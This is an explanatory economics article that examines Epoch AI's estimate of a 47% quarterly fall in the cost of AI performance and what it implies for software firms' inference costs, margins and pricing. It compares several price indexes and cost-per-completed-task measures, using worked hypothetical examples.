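# What a 47% quarterly fall in the cost of AI performance means for the software market

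## The argument that cheaper AI could reshape the software market

Many software firms now sell products that depend on AI models built by other companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A help-desk program uses a model to draft replies to customers, an accounting package to read invoices, and a programming tool to write code. The software firm pays each time its product uses the model. In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), David Roodman of the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had been falling by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year, which is why the estimate is also quoted as a 13-fold fall per year. By the start of October, technology journalists were writing about what this might do to the software business.

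### How a software firm pays for AI

Conventional software is expensive to write but very cheap to supply. Once the program exists, one more customer adds a little storage, a little server time and perhaps a support call. Software firms therefore tend to have a high gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product. A firm that charges $30 a month and spends $3 on delivering the service has a gross margin of 90%, out of which it pays for marketing and the salaries of the programmers writing the next version. Low running costs also suit the industry's traditional seat pricing, in which the customer pays a fixed amount for each person who may use the program. The seller's costs are about the same whether that person opens it twice a month or works in it all day.

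AI features do not fit this pattern, because every request uses computing hardware. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference, and a software firm can get it in two ways. It can pay an AI developer for each request it sends to the developer's model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. Or it can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, on hardware it owns or rents. This usually avoids the developer's fee, but the firm still has to pay for chips and electricity.

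Developers meter API use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. OpenAI suggests counting an English token as about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so 75 words are roughly 100 tokens. Input tokens are what the software sends, such as instructions, a document and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model generates, including the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering. Text that the developer's system has already processed and can reuse counts as cached input and costs much less. According to OpenAI's rate card, the company calculates the charge by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by the rate for that kind and adding the results.

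A model's list price is its posted rate per million tokens before discounts. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card effective 31 August, gives list prices ranging from Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 for input and $5 for output, to Claude Fable 5.1, at $10 and $50. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the successor to Fable 5.1 at $8 and $40.

Firms can pay much less than list price. Anthropic halves its rates for batch jobs, and its price card leaves out promotional offers. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cited data from the corporate spending platform Ramp showing that American businesses paid an effective price of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down from $1.15 in March. The September price is below Anthropic's standard rate for uncached input to the cheapest model on its card, presumably because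 cached text and cheaper models from other developers make up much of the total.

A hypothetical product shows how these rates affect a firm that charges a fixed price per seat. Suppose the firm charges $30 per seat per month and spends $3 on everything other than inference. Each user makes 20 requests a day, 21 working days a month. Each request sends the model 3,000 words of documents (4,000 tokens) and produces 2,000 tokens of output, including hidden reasoning. The results below use Anthropic's list prices, with no caching or discounts.

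| Model behind the feature | Inference per request | Inference per seat per month | Gross margin on the $30 seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.4 cents | $5.88 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.8 cents | $11.76 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11.2 cents | $47.04 | a loss of $20.04 |

The usage figures are made up, and real models differ in how many tokens they use for the same request. Still, the example shows why a 13-fold fall would interest a software executive. If the $47.04 bill shrank by that factor, it would be $3.62, and a seat that lost $20 a month would earn a gross margin of 78%. The firm could instead keep its margin thin and either cut the price or let the user make many more requests.

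### What TechSpot claimed

Skye Jacobs applied Epoch AI's estimate to software in TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (1 October 2026). The headline describes the falling cost as reshaping "the entire software market", but the summary at the top of the article refers to "the advanced software market". Jacobs defines neither phrase. The entire market includes payroll systems, games and the code inside washing machines, and much of this software does not use an AI model. "Advanced" software presumably means products that rely heavily on a capable model, which AI costs affect much more directly.

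Jacobs suggests two ways cheaper AI could reshape the software market. First, companies building or buying AI systems could afford more capable models for everyday use. In the article's example, OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents per question on a test of graduate-level science, and about a year and a half later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question. To explain such a drop, Jacobs suggests that a newer model may need less computing power or fewer tokens for the same task, and that providers may lower prices as they bring in more efficient systems.

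The other mechanism is that AI developers could find it harder to keep their pricing power, the ability to charge well above cost without losing customers to a rival. Jacobs argues that a model's quality is no longer enough by itself and that the cost of delivering it now matters just as much. Weaker pricing power would hurt the developers and, at least at first, help the software firms that buy from them.

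Jacobs sensibly cautions that Epoch AI did not measure the average price of every AI product or task. The article's comparisons, in which AI gets cheaper faster than older technologies did, rest on uneven records. The AI data begin in 2023, with estimates for earlier years, while the computing data end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973. Costs also fell unevenly across kinds of work. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, they barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. This suggests to Jacobs that no single cost curve covers every kind of reasoning. The point about average prices probably matters most for the software market, because a software firm's AI bill depends on the tasks its customers bring.

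The inference from cheaper AI to a reshaped software market seems to be Jacobs's own. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarized the Epoch AI research in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, and they treated what the trend means for the industry and whether it will last as open questions.

In *The price of AI is crashing*, published by the hardware news site Tom's Hardware a day before the TechSpot article, Martindale (2026) argued that loyalty to one vendor and subscription schemes have limited appeal when prices can fall this fast. If a buyer committed to paying $100 a month for a year for a certain amount of AI work, and the market price of that work fell at Epoch AI's rate, a competitor could offer it for $53 a month after one quarter, $28 after two, $15 after three and about $8 by the end of the contract. A buyer who expects this will want a short contract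 or one whose price moves with the market, and will avoid product designs that make it hard to change models.

The headline of a French trade article, *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute*, presented the fall in the cost of AI performance as a threat to the AI sector's margins. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), however, argued in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat to the leading developers than they look, because the developers' own models are getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

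The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had described versions of both TechSpot mechanisms before 2026, while o1 was still OpenAI's leading model. It argued that each tenfold fall in cost makes new uses commercially viable. For example, a model of the GPT-3 class could process every word spoken in a year by a person who talks for ten hours a day, for about $2. The firm also thought that developers seemed willing to give up the cheap end of the market and concentrate on the best models, where prices had held. At that time o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. In April 2025 a start-up backer wrote in Fortune (2025) that some companies were finding uses that looked wasteful at $1 per query and transformative at 1 cent. Both sources invest in young companies that stand to gain from cheap AI, which helps explain their enthusiasm but doesn't make their reasoning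 wrong.

### From AI costs to software prices

Jacobs does not explain how a lower cost of AI would affect the software that people buy. The conclusion requires something like the following claims to be true. They are a reconstruction of the argument, not TechSpot's wording.

1. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance is falling very fast and will go on falling.
2. The fall reaches what software firms pay for finished work.
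3. Inference is a large enough part of those firms' costs to matter.
4. Competition decides who keeps the saving.
5. Inference cost is the main thing holding some products back.

The opening premise combines a measurement with a forecast. Epoch AI's figure describes the recent past, but a firm deciding today what to build for 2028 depends on how far costs fall over the next two years. At an unchanged pace, they would fall a further 169-fold. If the pace slowed to a halving each year, they would fall only fourfold, and a product designed around the faster rate might never pay for itself.

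The cost of finished work matters to this argument because completing a customer's task is different from answering a benchmark question. If a customer wants a correct summary of a contract, the firm pays for however many attempts and checks it takes to produce one. The saving also may not come as a price cut. Anthropic's rate card lists the same standard price, $5 for input and $25 for output, for five successive Opus models, from 4.5 to 5. A software firm that moved from each model to the next would have got a newer model every time but paid the same rate per token. To lower its bill, it would have to finish the same work with fewer tokens or use a cheaper model that had become good enough.

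How much a firm could save from cheaper AI depends on the share of its revenue it spends on inference. A company that spends two cents of each dollar of revenue on inference can save at most two cents, however far the cost falls. A company that spends forty cents would save about thirty-seven cents if the cost fell 13-fold.

Who keeps the saving from cheaper AI depends on how much competition AI developers and software firms face. If developers can keep their prices up, they keep the saving and software firms' costs don't change. If they can't, software firms' costs fall. A software firm with few rivals can then hold its own prices and earn a higher gross margin, while one in a crowded field may have to pass the saving on to customers. Economists call the share passed on the pass-through. What Jacobs wrote about pricing power concerns developers and the firms that buy from them. So does an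 argument in an article from the business school IMD, that no vendor can charge much for a capability once a buyer can run an open-weight model that matches it. Neither point establishes what the people who use the software will pay.

Unlike the other premises, the one about products held back by cost concerns software that nobody sells yet. At the 11.2 cents per request from the earlier example, a service that reads all one million documents in a large company's archive would cost $112,000 per pass. If the cost fell thirteenfold, a pass would cost about $8,600, and a customer who would have refused the first price might well accept the second. But this only works if price was the obstacle. If customers stayed away because the service made too many mistakes, or because the company's lawyers would not let the documents leave the company, cheaper inference would not change their decision.

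The argument has two branches that can succeed or fail separately. The case for lower prices on existing software requires all of the first four premises. The case for new products doesn't require the premise about inference's current share of costs. A firm may spend little on AI now because it has set aside every idea that needed a lot of inference.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion covers only software that runs on AI models or soon could. It would extend to the "entire software market" in the headline only if AI features spread into ordinary programs that now lack them, or if AI made writing software so cheap that customers replaced the software they now buy with their own.

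## What Epoch AI's 47% figure measures

The argument's opening premise depends on an estimate by Roodman and Luke Emberson, a colleague at Epoch AI. They tracked the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of problems for testing AI models. This "fixed-performance cost" can fall a long way while the price of each existing model stays the same.

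### From test scores to a rate of decline

The method starts with a benchmark and a score, for example 60% of the questions right. For models that reach the score, the researchers estimate the cost per question, which depends on how many tokens a model uses and the price of each token. A model may have several settings for how long it reasons, each with its own score and cost. The researchers find the cheapest option that reaches the score, repeat the search at later dates, and calculate how fast the cost has fallen. Doing this on five benchmarks gives rates that average about 47% per quarter.

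Suppose that in January the cheapest model to reach 60% costs 10 cents per question. In April a rival reaches 60% at 12 cents, and in May a company releases a model that costs only 1 cent per question but scores 55%. Neither changes the fixed-performance cost, because the first model is more expensive and the second scores too low. In July a new model reaches 60% for 3 cents. The fixed-performance cost has gone from 10 cents to 3 in two quarters, an average fall of about 45% per quarter, although no company has cut the price of a model it already sold.

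Real prices behave much like this. In *The Price of Progress*, an MIT study, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found only one proprietary model in their data whose token price changed after release. A software firm that stays with the same proprietary model will therefore benefit little from the trend.

Compounding the 47% quarterly fall over four quarters gives the 13-fold yearly figure, because 0.53 to the fourth power is about 0.079, or roughly one-thirteenth. At that rate, the cost halves about every 3.3 months.

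The main benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. The others test mathematics and games of skill, and include FrontierMath and a set of chess puzzles. All these tasks have definite right answers, so they are easy to score, but they differ from work such as replying to an angry customer, where there is no single right answer.

The average covers a wide spread. The quarterly and yearly rates below come from Roodman and Bye, and the halving times follow from them.

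| What the rate covers | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13-fold | 3.3 months |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold | 3.7–4.2 months |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold | 2.8–3 months |
| A score that models have only just reached | 66% | 75-fold | 1.9 months |
| A score that models reached two years ago | 32% | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |

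Small differences in the quarterly rate compound into large differences over a year. A fall of 43% per quarter cuts the cost about tenfold in a year, while a fall of 52% cuts it about 19-fold.

Costs also fall less steadily than the rates imply. The cost of a fixed level of performance changes only when a cheaper model reaches that level or a price changes, so it can stay flat for months and then drop all at once, as it did on FrontierMath in mid-2026. A software firm that budgets for a steady 47% fall per quarter could easily go a year without any decline.

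FrontierMath costs did fall at some scores, though. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compared two models that each got about 27% of the problems right. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold per year.

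### Checking the 30-cent example

Most coverage of the estimate repeated the GPQA Diamond example, in which the cost of a question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye put this at a 725-fold drop in just under 18 months. At their average rate of 47% per quarter, the cost would have fallen 45-fold, to about two-thirds of a cent. The example works out at about 67% per quarter, close to the rate for a score that models have only just reached. Prices fall fastest at that stage, so the example is not typical of what a firm can expect.

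The example also gets either the name or the release date of the earlier model wrong. Roodman and Bye say it was o3, released on 31 January 2025, and both Tabarrok and TechSpot repeated the model and the month. But OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on that day, and Epoch AI's own table of model releases dates o3 to 16 April 2025. If the model was o3-mini, the 18 months are right and the cost fell about 80-fold per year. If it was o3, the same drop took only about 15 months, and the yearly rate was well over 100-fold. The 47% average doesn't depend on this one pair of models, so the error matters mainly to people who quote the example.

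Roodman and Bye give the score as 75%, while TechSpot describes Epoch AI's main threshold as 81.25%. These are probably the same level of performance. Each GPQA Diamond question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right. A score of 81.25% is exactly three-quarters of the way from 25% to 100%, which suggests that the 75% figure is adjusted for guessing.

### Why older capabilities get cheaper more slowly

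The fall in cost slows over time, which may be more useful for software firms to know than the average rate. The cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% per quarter when models first reach it, and by 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down, and that this effect then fades.

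Gundlach and colleagues found a related pattern when they grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and followed the cheapest models in each group. Prices fell 31-fold per year in the highest-scoring group but only 1.7-fold, or about 12% per quarter, in the lowest. Models had reached most of the low scores long before, so this could be the same slowing with age. It could also be that methods for making models cheaper work better on more capable ones, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Their comparison cannot separate the two because the low scores are also mostly the old ones.

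How far a firm's AI costs are likely to fall depends on how long models have had the ability its product relies on. Suppose a bookkeeping program needs a model that reads invoices accurately, and models could already do this two years ago. The best guess is that its AI costs will fall by a factor of 4.7 over the next year, and perhaps by less after that. A firm selling something that became possible last month can hope for a much larger fall, but from a much higher starting cost.

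### What drives the cost down

Gundlach and colleagues published a first version of their study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. It covers prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged for them. Then they fitted this equation:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

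The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient of interest, β₂, is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. The main results exclude any model that was worse than an earlier one on both score and cost, since a buyer who cares only about those two things would not choose it.

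They summarize the result as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. To find the causes, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models alone. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware, and better technology is the likely reason when that price falls. They then removed the effect of cheaper chips, using an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% per year. They attribute the remaining fall, about threefold per year, to algorithmic progress, meaning every technical improvement other than hardware.

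The table shows the arithmetic for GPQA Diamond and for AIME, a set of practice papers for an American school mathematics competition. The bottom row is the rate for all models divided by the rate for open-weight models. Multiplying the three parts gives the total.

| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
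| Part from cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part from better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Remainder, probably from competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

The algorithmic part is nearly the same on both tests, but the remainder differs, so it is hard to say how much competition contributes in general. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap between closed and open models to shrinking profit margins, but anything else that lowers the price of a closed model more than an open one would be counted in the same row.

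Epoch AI's February article describes several kinds of algorithmic progress. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one (distillation), which gives similar answers and costs less to run. They can train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. They can also produce each token with less computing, for instance by compressing the data a model keeps in memory while it processes a text.

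The uncertainty is large. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% confidence interval runs from a 2.4-fold fall per year to an 11.5-fold one, and on AIME from 5.3-fold to 26-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also tried SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real faults in software. This test is the closest to work that a software firm might sell, but the evidence for it is the weakest, with only 13 data points. The central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall in cost per year, with an interval from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall.

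### How the estimate compares with others

Epoch AI's earlier estimates showed steeper falls. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, a March 2025 study by Adamczewski, Ben Cottier and two colleagues, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year across six benchmarks, depending on the benchmark and the score being matched. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold per year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI noted at the time that they might not last.

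That study measured the price per token, which is a serious weakness because a reasoning model may be expensive to use even at a low price per token, as it writes thousands of tokens before it answers. In its February article, Epoch AI conceded that the older analysis ignored reasoning models and was probably very sensitive to developers tuning their models to the tests. It gave a very rough estimate of 5- to 10-fold per year for the trend.

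The newer estimates measure the cost of answering a question, so they include the cost of extra tokens. Roodman and Emberson estimate that this cost falls 13-fold a year, and the MIT group estimates 5- to 10-fold, but the gap is smaller than it seems. The MIT group's confidence interval for AIME includes 13, although its interval for GPQA Diamond ends just below it. The MIT data also end in November 2025, too early to include the sharp drop on FrontierMath.

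All these estimates hold performance fixed, so they don't apply to a firm that always wants the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold per year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

In Epoch AI's comparison with older technologies, Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of AI performance fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. These multiples compare proportional rates. Battery costs fell about 100-fold in 33 years, and at that pace a 13-fold fall would take about 18 years, compared with one year for AI.

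However, comparing records of different lengths probably favors AI. The AI series covers only five years, while the others cover between 21 years (DNA sequencing) and 81 years (electricity), according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Averages over long periods include slow years, and AI has not yet had time for many. AI's lead would probably shrink if it were compared with the best five years of each older technology, but that wouldn't change what software firms pay for AI.

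### Benchmarks as a stand-in for market cost

Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, though they think their numbers are reasonably accurate. The main danger is that a cheap model can match an expensive one on a benchmark but do worse on a customer's work. Epoch AI's February article raised this concern about distilled models, which tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. If that is happening, some of the measured fall in cost is a fall in quality that the benchmark didn't detect.

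Leaked test questions could have a similar effect. If a benchmark's questions turn up in a model's training data, the model may remember answers it could not have worked out. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses benchmark scores to build a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality. Leaving out the benchmarks that showed signs of leaks hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it moved the index's rate of change by 0.49 log points per year, a factor of about 1.6. The index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, and the leaks distorted those distances. Even with those benchmarks included, Zhu's index shows a far slower fall than Epoch AI's estimate, partly because it follows posted prices per token across the market instead of the cheapest way to pass a test.

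Even with a correction of that size, the cost would still fall about eightfold per year (13 divided by 1.6). Epoch AI's data may contain more or less of this distortion than Zhu's.

Buyers also want things that a benchmark score leaves out, such as quick responses or good writing in Portuguese. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, not just those with the best combinations of score and cost, the yearly fall in cost shrank to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and 7-fold on AIME. They think this is because developers design many models for other goals. A software firm with several requirements will often have to reject the cheapest model that reaches the score, so its costs will probably fall more slowly than Epoch AI's 47% a quarter.

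### Losses that investors pay for

Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, asked how the estimate accounts for AI companies' losses. Investors have let these companies spend far more than they earn. If a developer sells its models below cost, a falling price may mean only that investors are covering more of the cost. Lehr expects the curve would be much flatter if it included the losses.

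But a subsidy that stays a constant proportion of cost doesn't change how fast prices fall. If developers had charged half of what inference cost them in 2023 and still charged half in 2026, price and cost would have fallen equally fast. Only a growing subsidy can make prices fall faster than costs, and it would have to grow quickly. Suppose the true cost fell fivefold per year while the price fell 13-fold. After three years, a developer that began by charging exactly what inference cost would be charging about 6% of its cost, which is hard to believe across a whole market. If the true cost fell tenfold per year instead, the developer would be charging a little under half of its cost after three years, which is much easier to imagine.

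The open-weight results suggest that most of the decline is real and not the result of subsidies. A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model has no research on that model to pay for and little reason to sell it at a loss for long. Yet the price of reaching a fixed score with open-weight models fell more than 4.5-fold per year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. This isn't proof, because some hosting companies also have generous investors. Subsidies could explain part of the additional fall among closed models, which was a factor of 2.5 on AIME, but the method cannot distinguish a developer that gave up some of its profit from one that started selling at a loss.

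A subsidized price is still a low price for a software firm, but the firm should worry that investors may stop funding the subsidy. Whether AI developers lose money on inference itself or on training the next model is a question about their finances and pricing power.

### Whether the fall has to continue

The premise's claim about past price falls is well supported. Estimates of the speed differ, but even a fivefold fall per year would cut a $10,000 monthly bill to $2,000 in twelve months for a firm that could capture all of it. Roodman and Bye also found rougher evidence that the 13-fold annual pace goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. Older price data fit this fairly well, since the price of matching GPT-3 on a general-knowledge test fell from $60 per million tokens then to 7 cents by October 2024, or about tenfold per year.

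The forecast is weaker because the causes of the decline will not all last equally long. Competition can reduce profit margins only until none are left. Without the part of the decline that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition, their estimates drop to about 4.6-fold per year. Algorithmic improvements account for most of the remaining decline, but Epoch AI's February article pointed to a possible limit. Below some unknown size, a model is probably too small for general work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, however well its developer distills it.

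However, the average rate of decline could stay high as long as developers keep reaching new levels of performance, because the cost of each new level falls fastest at first. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for work that AI has only recently become able to do than for work it has done for years.

Suppose a feature planned for late 2028 would cost $1 per use today and relies on an ability that models have had for two years. In two years, it would cost about 0.6 cents per use if costs fell at the average rate of 13-fold per year, but 4.5 cents if they fell at the 4.7-fold rate for older capabilities. If the product makes money only when a use costs less than 2 cents, a company that assumed the average rate would build the feature, while one that assumed the rate for older capabilities would wait.

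## Why the bill for finished work can fall more slowly

A software firm's customers pay for finished work, such as drafted replies, corrected invoices and working code. The argument's second premise is that the fall in Epoch AI's measure also applies to the cost of this work. But "the price of AI" can mean at least four things, and each can fall at a different rate in the same market over the same year.

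### Four prices in one market

The fixed-performance cost is the one Roodman estimated: the lowest cost per question at a given benchmark score.

Each list price applies to a single model, so statisticians use a matched-model index to get a trend from list prices. The index averages the price changes of models on sale in both months being compared, which leaves out any model that is new in the second month.

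A quality-adjusted price index uses the prices and capabilities of all models on sale, including new ones, to estimate how much the price of a token would have changed if capability had stayed the same.

The cost per completed task is the average amount a buyer spends to get one task done correctly, including spending on failed attempts.

In the hypothetical market below, models A and B are on sale all year at unchanged prices, and C arrives in December. B and C have the same benchmark score, which puts both at capability level 2, and each uses 5,000 tokens per benchmark question. The customer needs to fix a bug in a large program, which A cannot do.

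| Model | On sale | Price per million tokens | Capability | Tokens per attempt at the job | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All year | $1 | 1 | – | None |
| B | All year | $4 | 2 | 1 million | 80% |
| C | From December | $0.50 | 2 | 4 million | 50% |

In January the cheapest way to reach B's score costs 2 cents per question. In December C reaches that score for a quarter of a cent, so the fixed-performance cost has fallen by 87.5%. The matched-model index has not changed, because A and B cost the same as before. The quality-adjusted index has fallen by 45%. It comes from a regression on the five prices (two in January, three in December), with the same premium for a step of capability in both months. The fall is smaller than 87.5% because the regression also includes the December prices of A and B, which are still on sale at their old prices.

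For the customer's job, B costs $4 per attempt and succeeds four times in five, so each repaired program costs $5. C costs $2 per attempt, even though it uses four times as many tokens, but half of its attempts fail, so each repaired program costs $4. A firm that sells repaired programs would save a fifth of its AI costs in a year when the benchmark cost fell eightfold.

### What happened to prices across the market

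Economists often state these rates in log points, the change in the natural logarithm of the price. A fall of x log points multiplies the price by e⁻ˣ. For small changes this is nearly the same as the percentage, so 0.07 log points is a fall of about 7%. The two diverge for larger changes. A fall of 0.5 log points is about 40%, and Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall is about 2.6 log points.

The November 2026 version of Zhu's index covers text and code models sold through APIs. It combines 21,024 posted prices, for 3,208 models from 86 providers, with 4,605 benchmark scores. Nearly all the prices come from archived copies of web pages. No benchmark has scores for every model, so Zhu estimated one capability figure per model from all its scores together, with a method that educational researchers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The index comes from this regression:

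log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

Here β is the premium for extra capability, and the month effects measure how the price changed at constant capability. Zhu refitted the equation over successive 13-month windows because the premium shrank over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% per year and the quality-adjusted index by 40% per year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average posted price rose slightly over the same months, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from better models, which were released at prices close to those of the models they surpassed.

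The fall came in jumps. Half of it occurred in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. From January to July 2026, the central estimate is that the index rose by 0.05 log points, though the interval runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28.

The size of the fall also depends on how Zhu treats errors in the capability figures. The yearly rate ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 across three statistical treatments, with and without six benchmarks that show signs of leaked questions. The first version of the paper gave 0.73, but it included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages, and the change of source moved the index.

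Zhu's posted prices don't reflect discounts or any shift by buyers to cheaper models. The effective price per token fell 41% between March and September 2026 in the Ramp data on American businesses.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a faster decline. Between February 2024 and October 2026, quality-adjusted prices fell by 71% per year, or about 1.24 log points, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. The estimate uses weekly data and gives more weight to models that customers used more. It holds constant each model's capability, speed and maximum input length, whether it reasons before answering, and whether its weights are open.

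Zhang and colleagues' matched-model index fell only 14% per year. Weighted by use, it rose about 11% per year, because two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at low prices that their developers later raised.

Two estimates based on an index of model capability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis are steeper than Epoch AI's. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that the cost of running evaluations falls about 73-fold per year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the company CatalystNeuro, found that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

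| Measure | Period | Yearly fall in log points | Yearly fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running evaluations (*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*) | Not stated | 4.3 | 99% |
| Cost per task at a fixed capability (CatalystNeuro) | Year to August 2026 | 3.4 | 97% |
| Fixed-performance cost (Roodman) | 2023 to 2026 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Benchmark cost at a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.6 to 2.3 | 80% to 90% |
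| Quality-adjusted price per token, weighted by use (Zhang and colleagues) | February 2024 to October 2026 | 1.24 | 71% |
| Quality-adjusted price, OECD index as converted by Zhu | March 2023 to January 2025 | 0.88 | 59% |
| Cheapest token from a model above a fixed capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.46 to 0.84 | 37% to 57% |
| Quality-adjusted price per token, every listing equal (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 | 40% |
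| Average price paid per token (Zhang and colleagues) | February 2024 to October 2026 | 0.19 | 17% |
| Matched-model index, unweighted (Zhang and colleagues) | February 2024 to October 2026 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Matched-model index (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Quality-adjusted price per completed task (Zhu) | Up to July 2026 | No fall established | – |

### Why the rates differ

Roodman followed only the cheapest model that could reach a given score, while Zhu's main index gave every listing in the market the same weight, including models that hardly anybody buys. But Zhang and colleagues found that ten models took 88% of the revenue on OpenRouter in a typical week. Zhu tested the effect of weighting on 56 models for which usage data existed in 2025. The quality-adjusted price of these models fell by 1.94 log points per year unweighted and by 3.07 when weighted by use, which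 is faster than Epoch AI's rate. The test covers one marketplace in one year, so it can't correct the main index, but it suggests that the index understates what active buyers gained.

However, the choice between tracking the cheapest model and tracking the whole market cannot fully explain the difference. When Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, as Roodman did, the price still fell by only 0.46 log points per year at the lower of two levels and 0.84 at the higher.

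Zhu measured the price per token, whereas Roodman measured the cost per question, which is closer to a software firm's bill. The two can move in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini on FrontierMath at a third of the cost, even though its tokens were more expensive.

The data also cover different periods. Zhu's end in July 2026, about when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap model in Epoch AI's best-known example. Because new models cause most of the movement, shifting the start or end date by a month can change the result. If Zhu's index started in February 2025 rather than January, its yearly fall would be 0.43 instead of 0.51.

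The choice of threshold has an even larger effect. In log points, Roodman and Bye's rates are about 4.3 per year for a score models have only just reached and 1.5 for one they reached two years ago. The slower rate is not far from the one Zhang and colleagues found for the market. So the studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, and which rate is relevant to a firm depends on how it buys AI.

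### The cost of a correct result

None of the price indexes tells a firm what a finished task costs. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a simple formula for this:

cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

If a quarter of attempts succeed, a buyer needs four on average, so a correct answer costs four times as much as an attempt. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite, however low the price per attempt. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the chance of success on the next try. In practice, a model that fails a hard task often fails it again, so the formula underestimates the cost of such tasks.

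Erol and colleagues also compared models with human experts, who served as a fallback for problems a model could not solve. In their data from 2024 and early 2025, the best choice depended heavily on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, the reasoning model o1 cost about 350 times as much per problem as the small GPT-4o mini. For problems from the AIME mathematics competition, o1 with an expert as fallback cost $2.85 per problem, while GPT-4o with the same fallback cost $14.01. Although o1's tokens were more expensive, it was cheaper there because it left fewer problems to the expert. On hard quantitative problems, the lowest available cost of a correct result halved every few months.

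A business usually also has to pay to check whether the answer is right. Suppose a property firm uses AI to extract the main terms from leases. Model X costs 40 cents per attempt and gets 80% of leases right. Model Y costs 10 cents and gets 50% right. The cost-of-pass, which excludes checking, is 50 cents for X and 20 cents for Y, so Y looks cheaper.

If a person must check each attempt, at a cost of $1, a correct lease costs $1.75 with X ($1.40 ÷ 0.8) and $2.20 with Y ($1.10 ÷ 0.5), so X is the better buy. If the cost of running X then falls 13-fold, or 92%, a correct lease costs $1.29. That is only 26% less, because nearly all the remaining cost is the checking. To save much more, the firm would need a more accurate model or a cheaper way to check.

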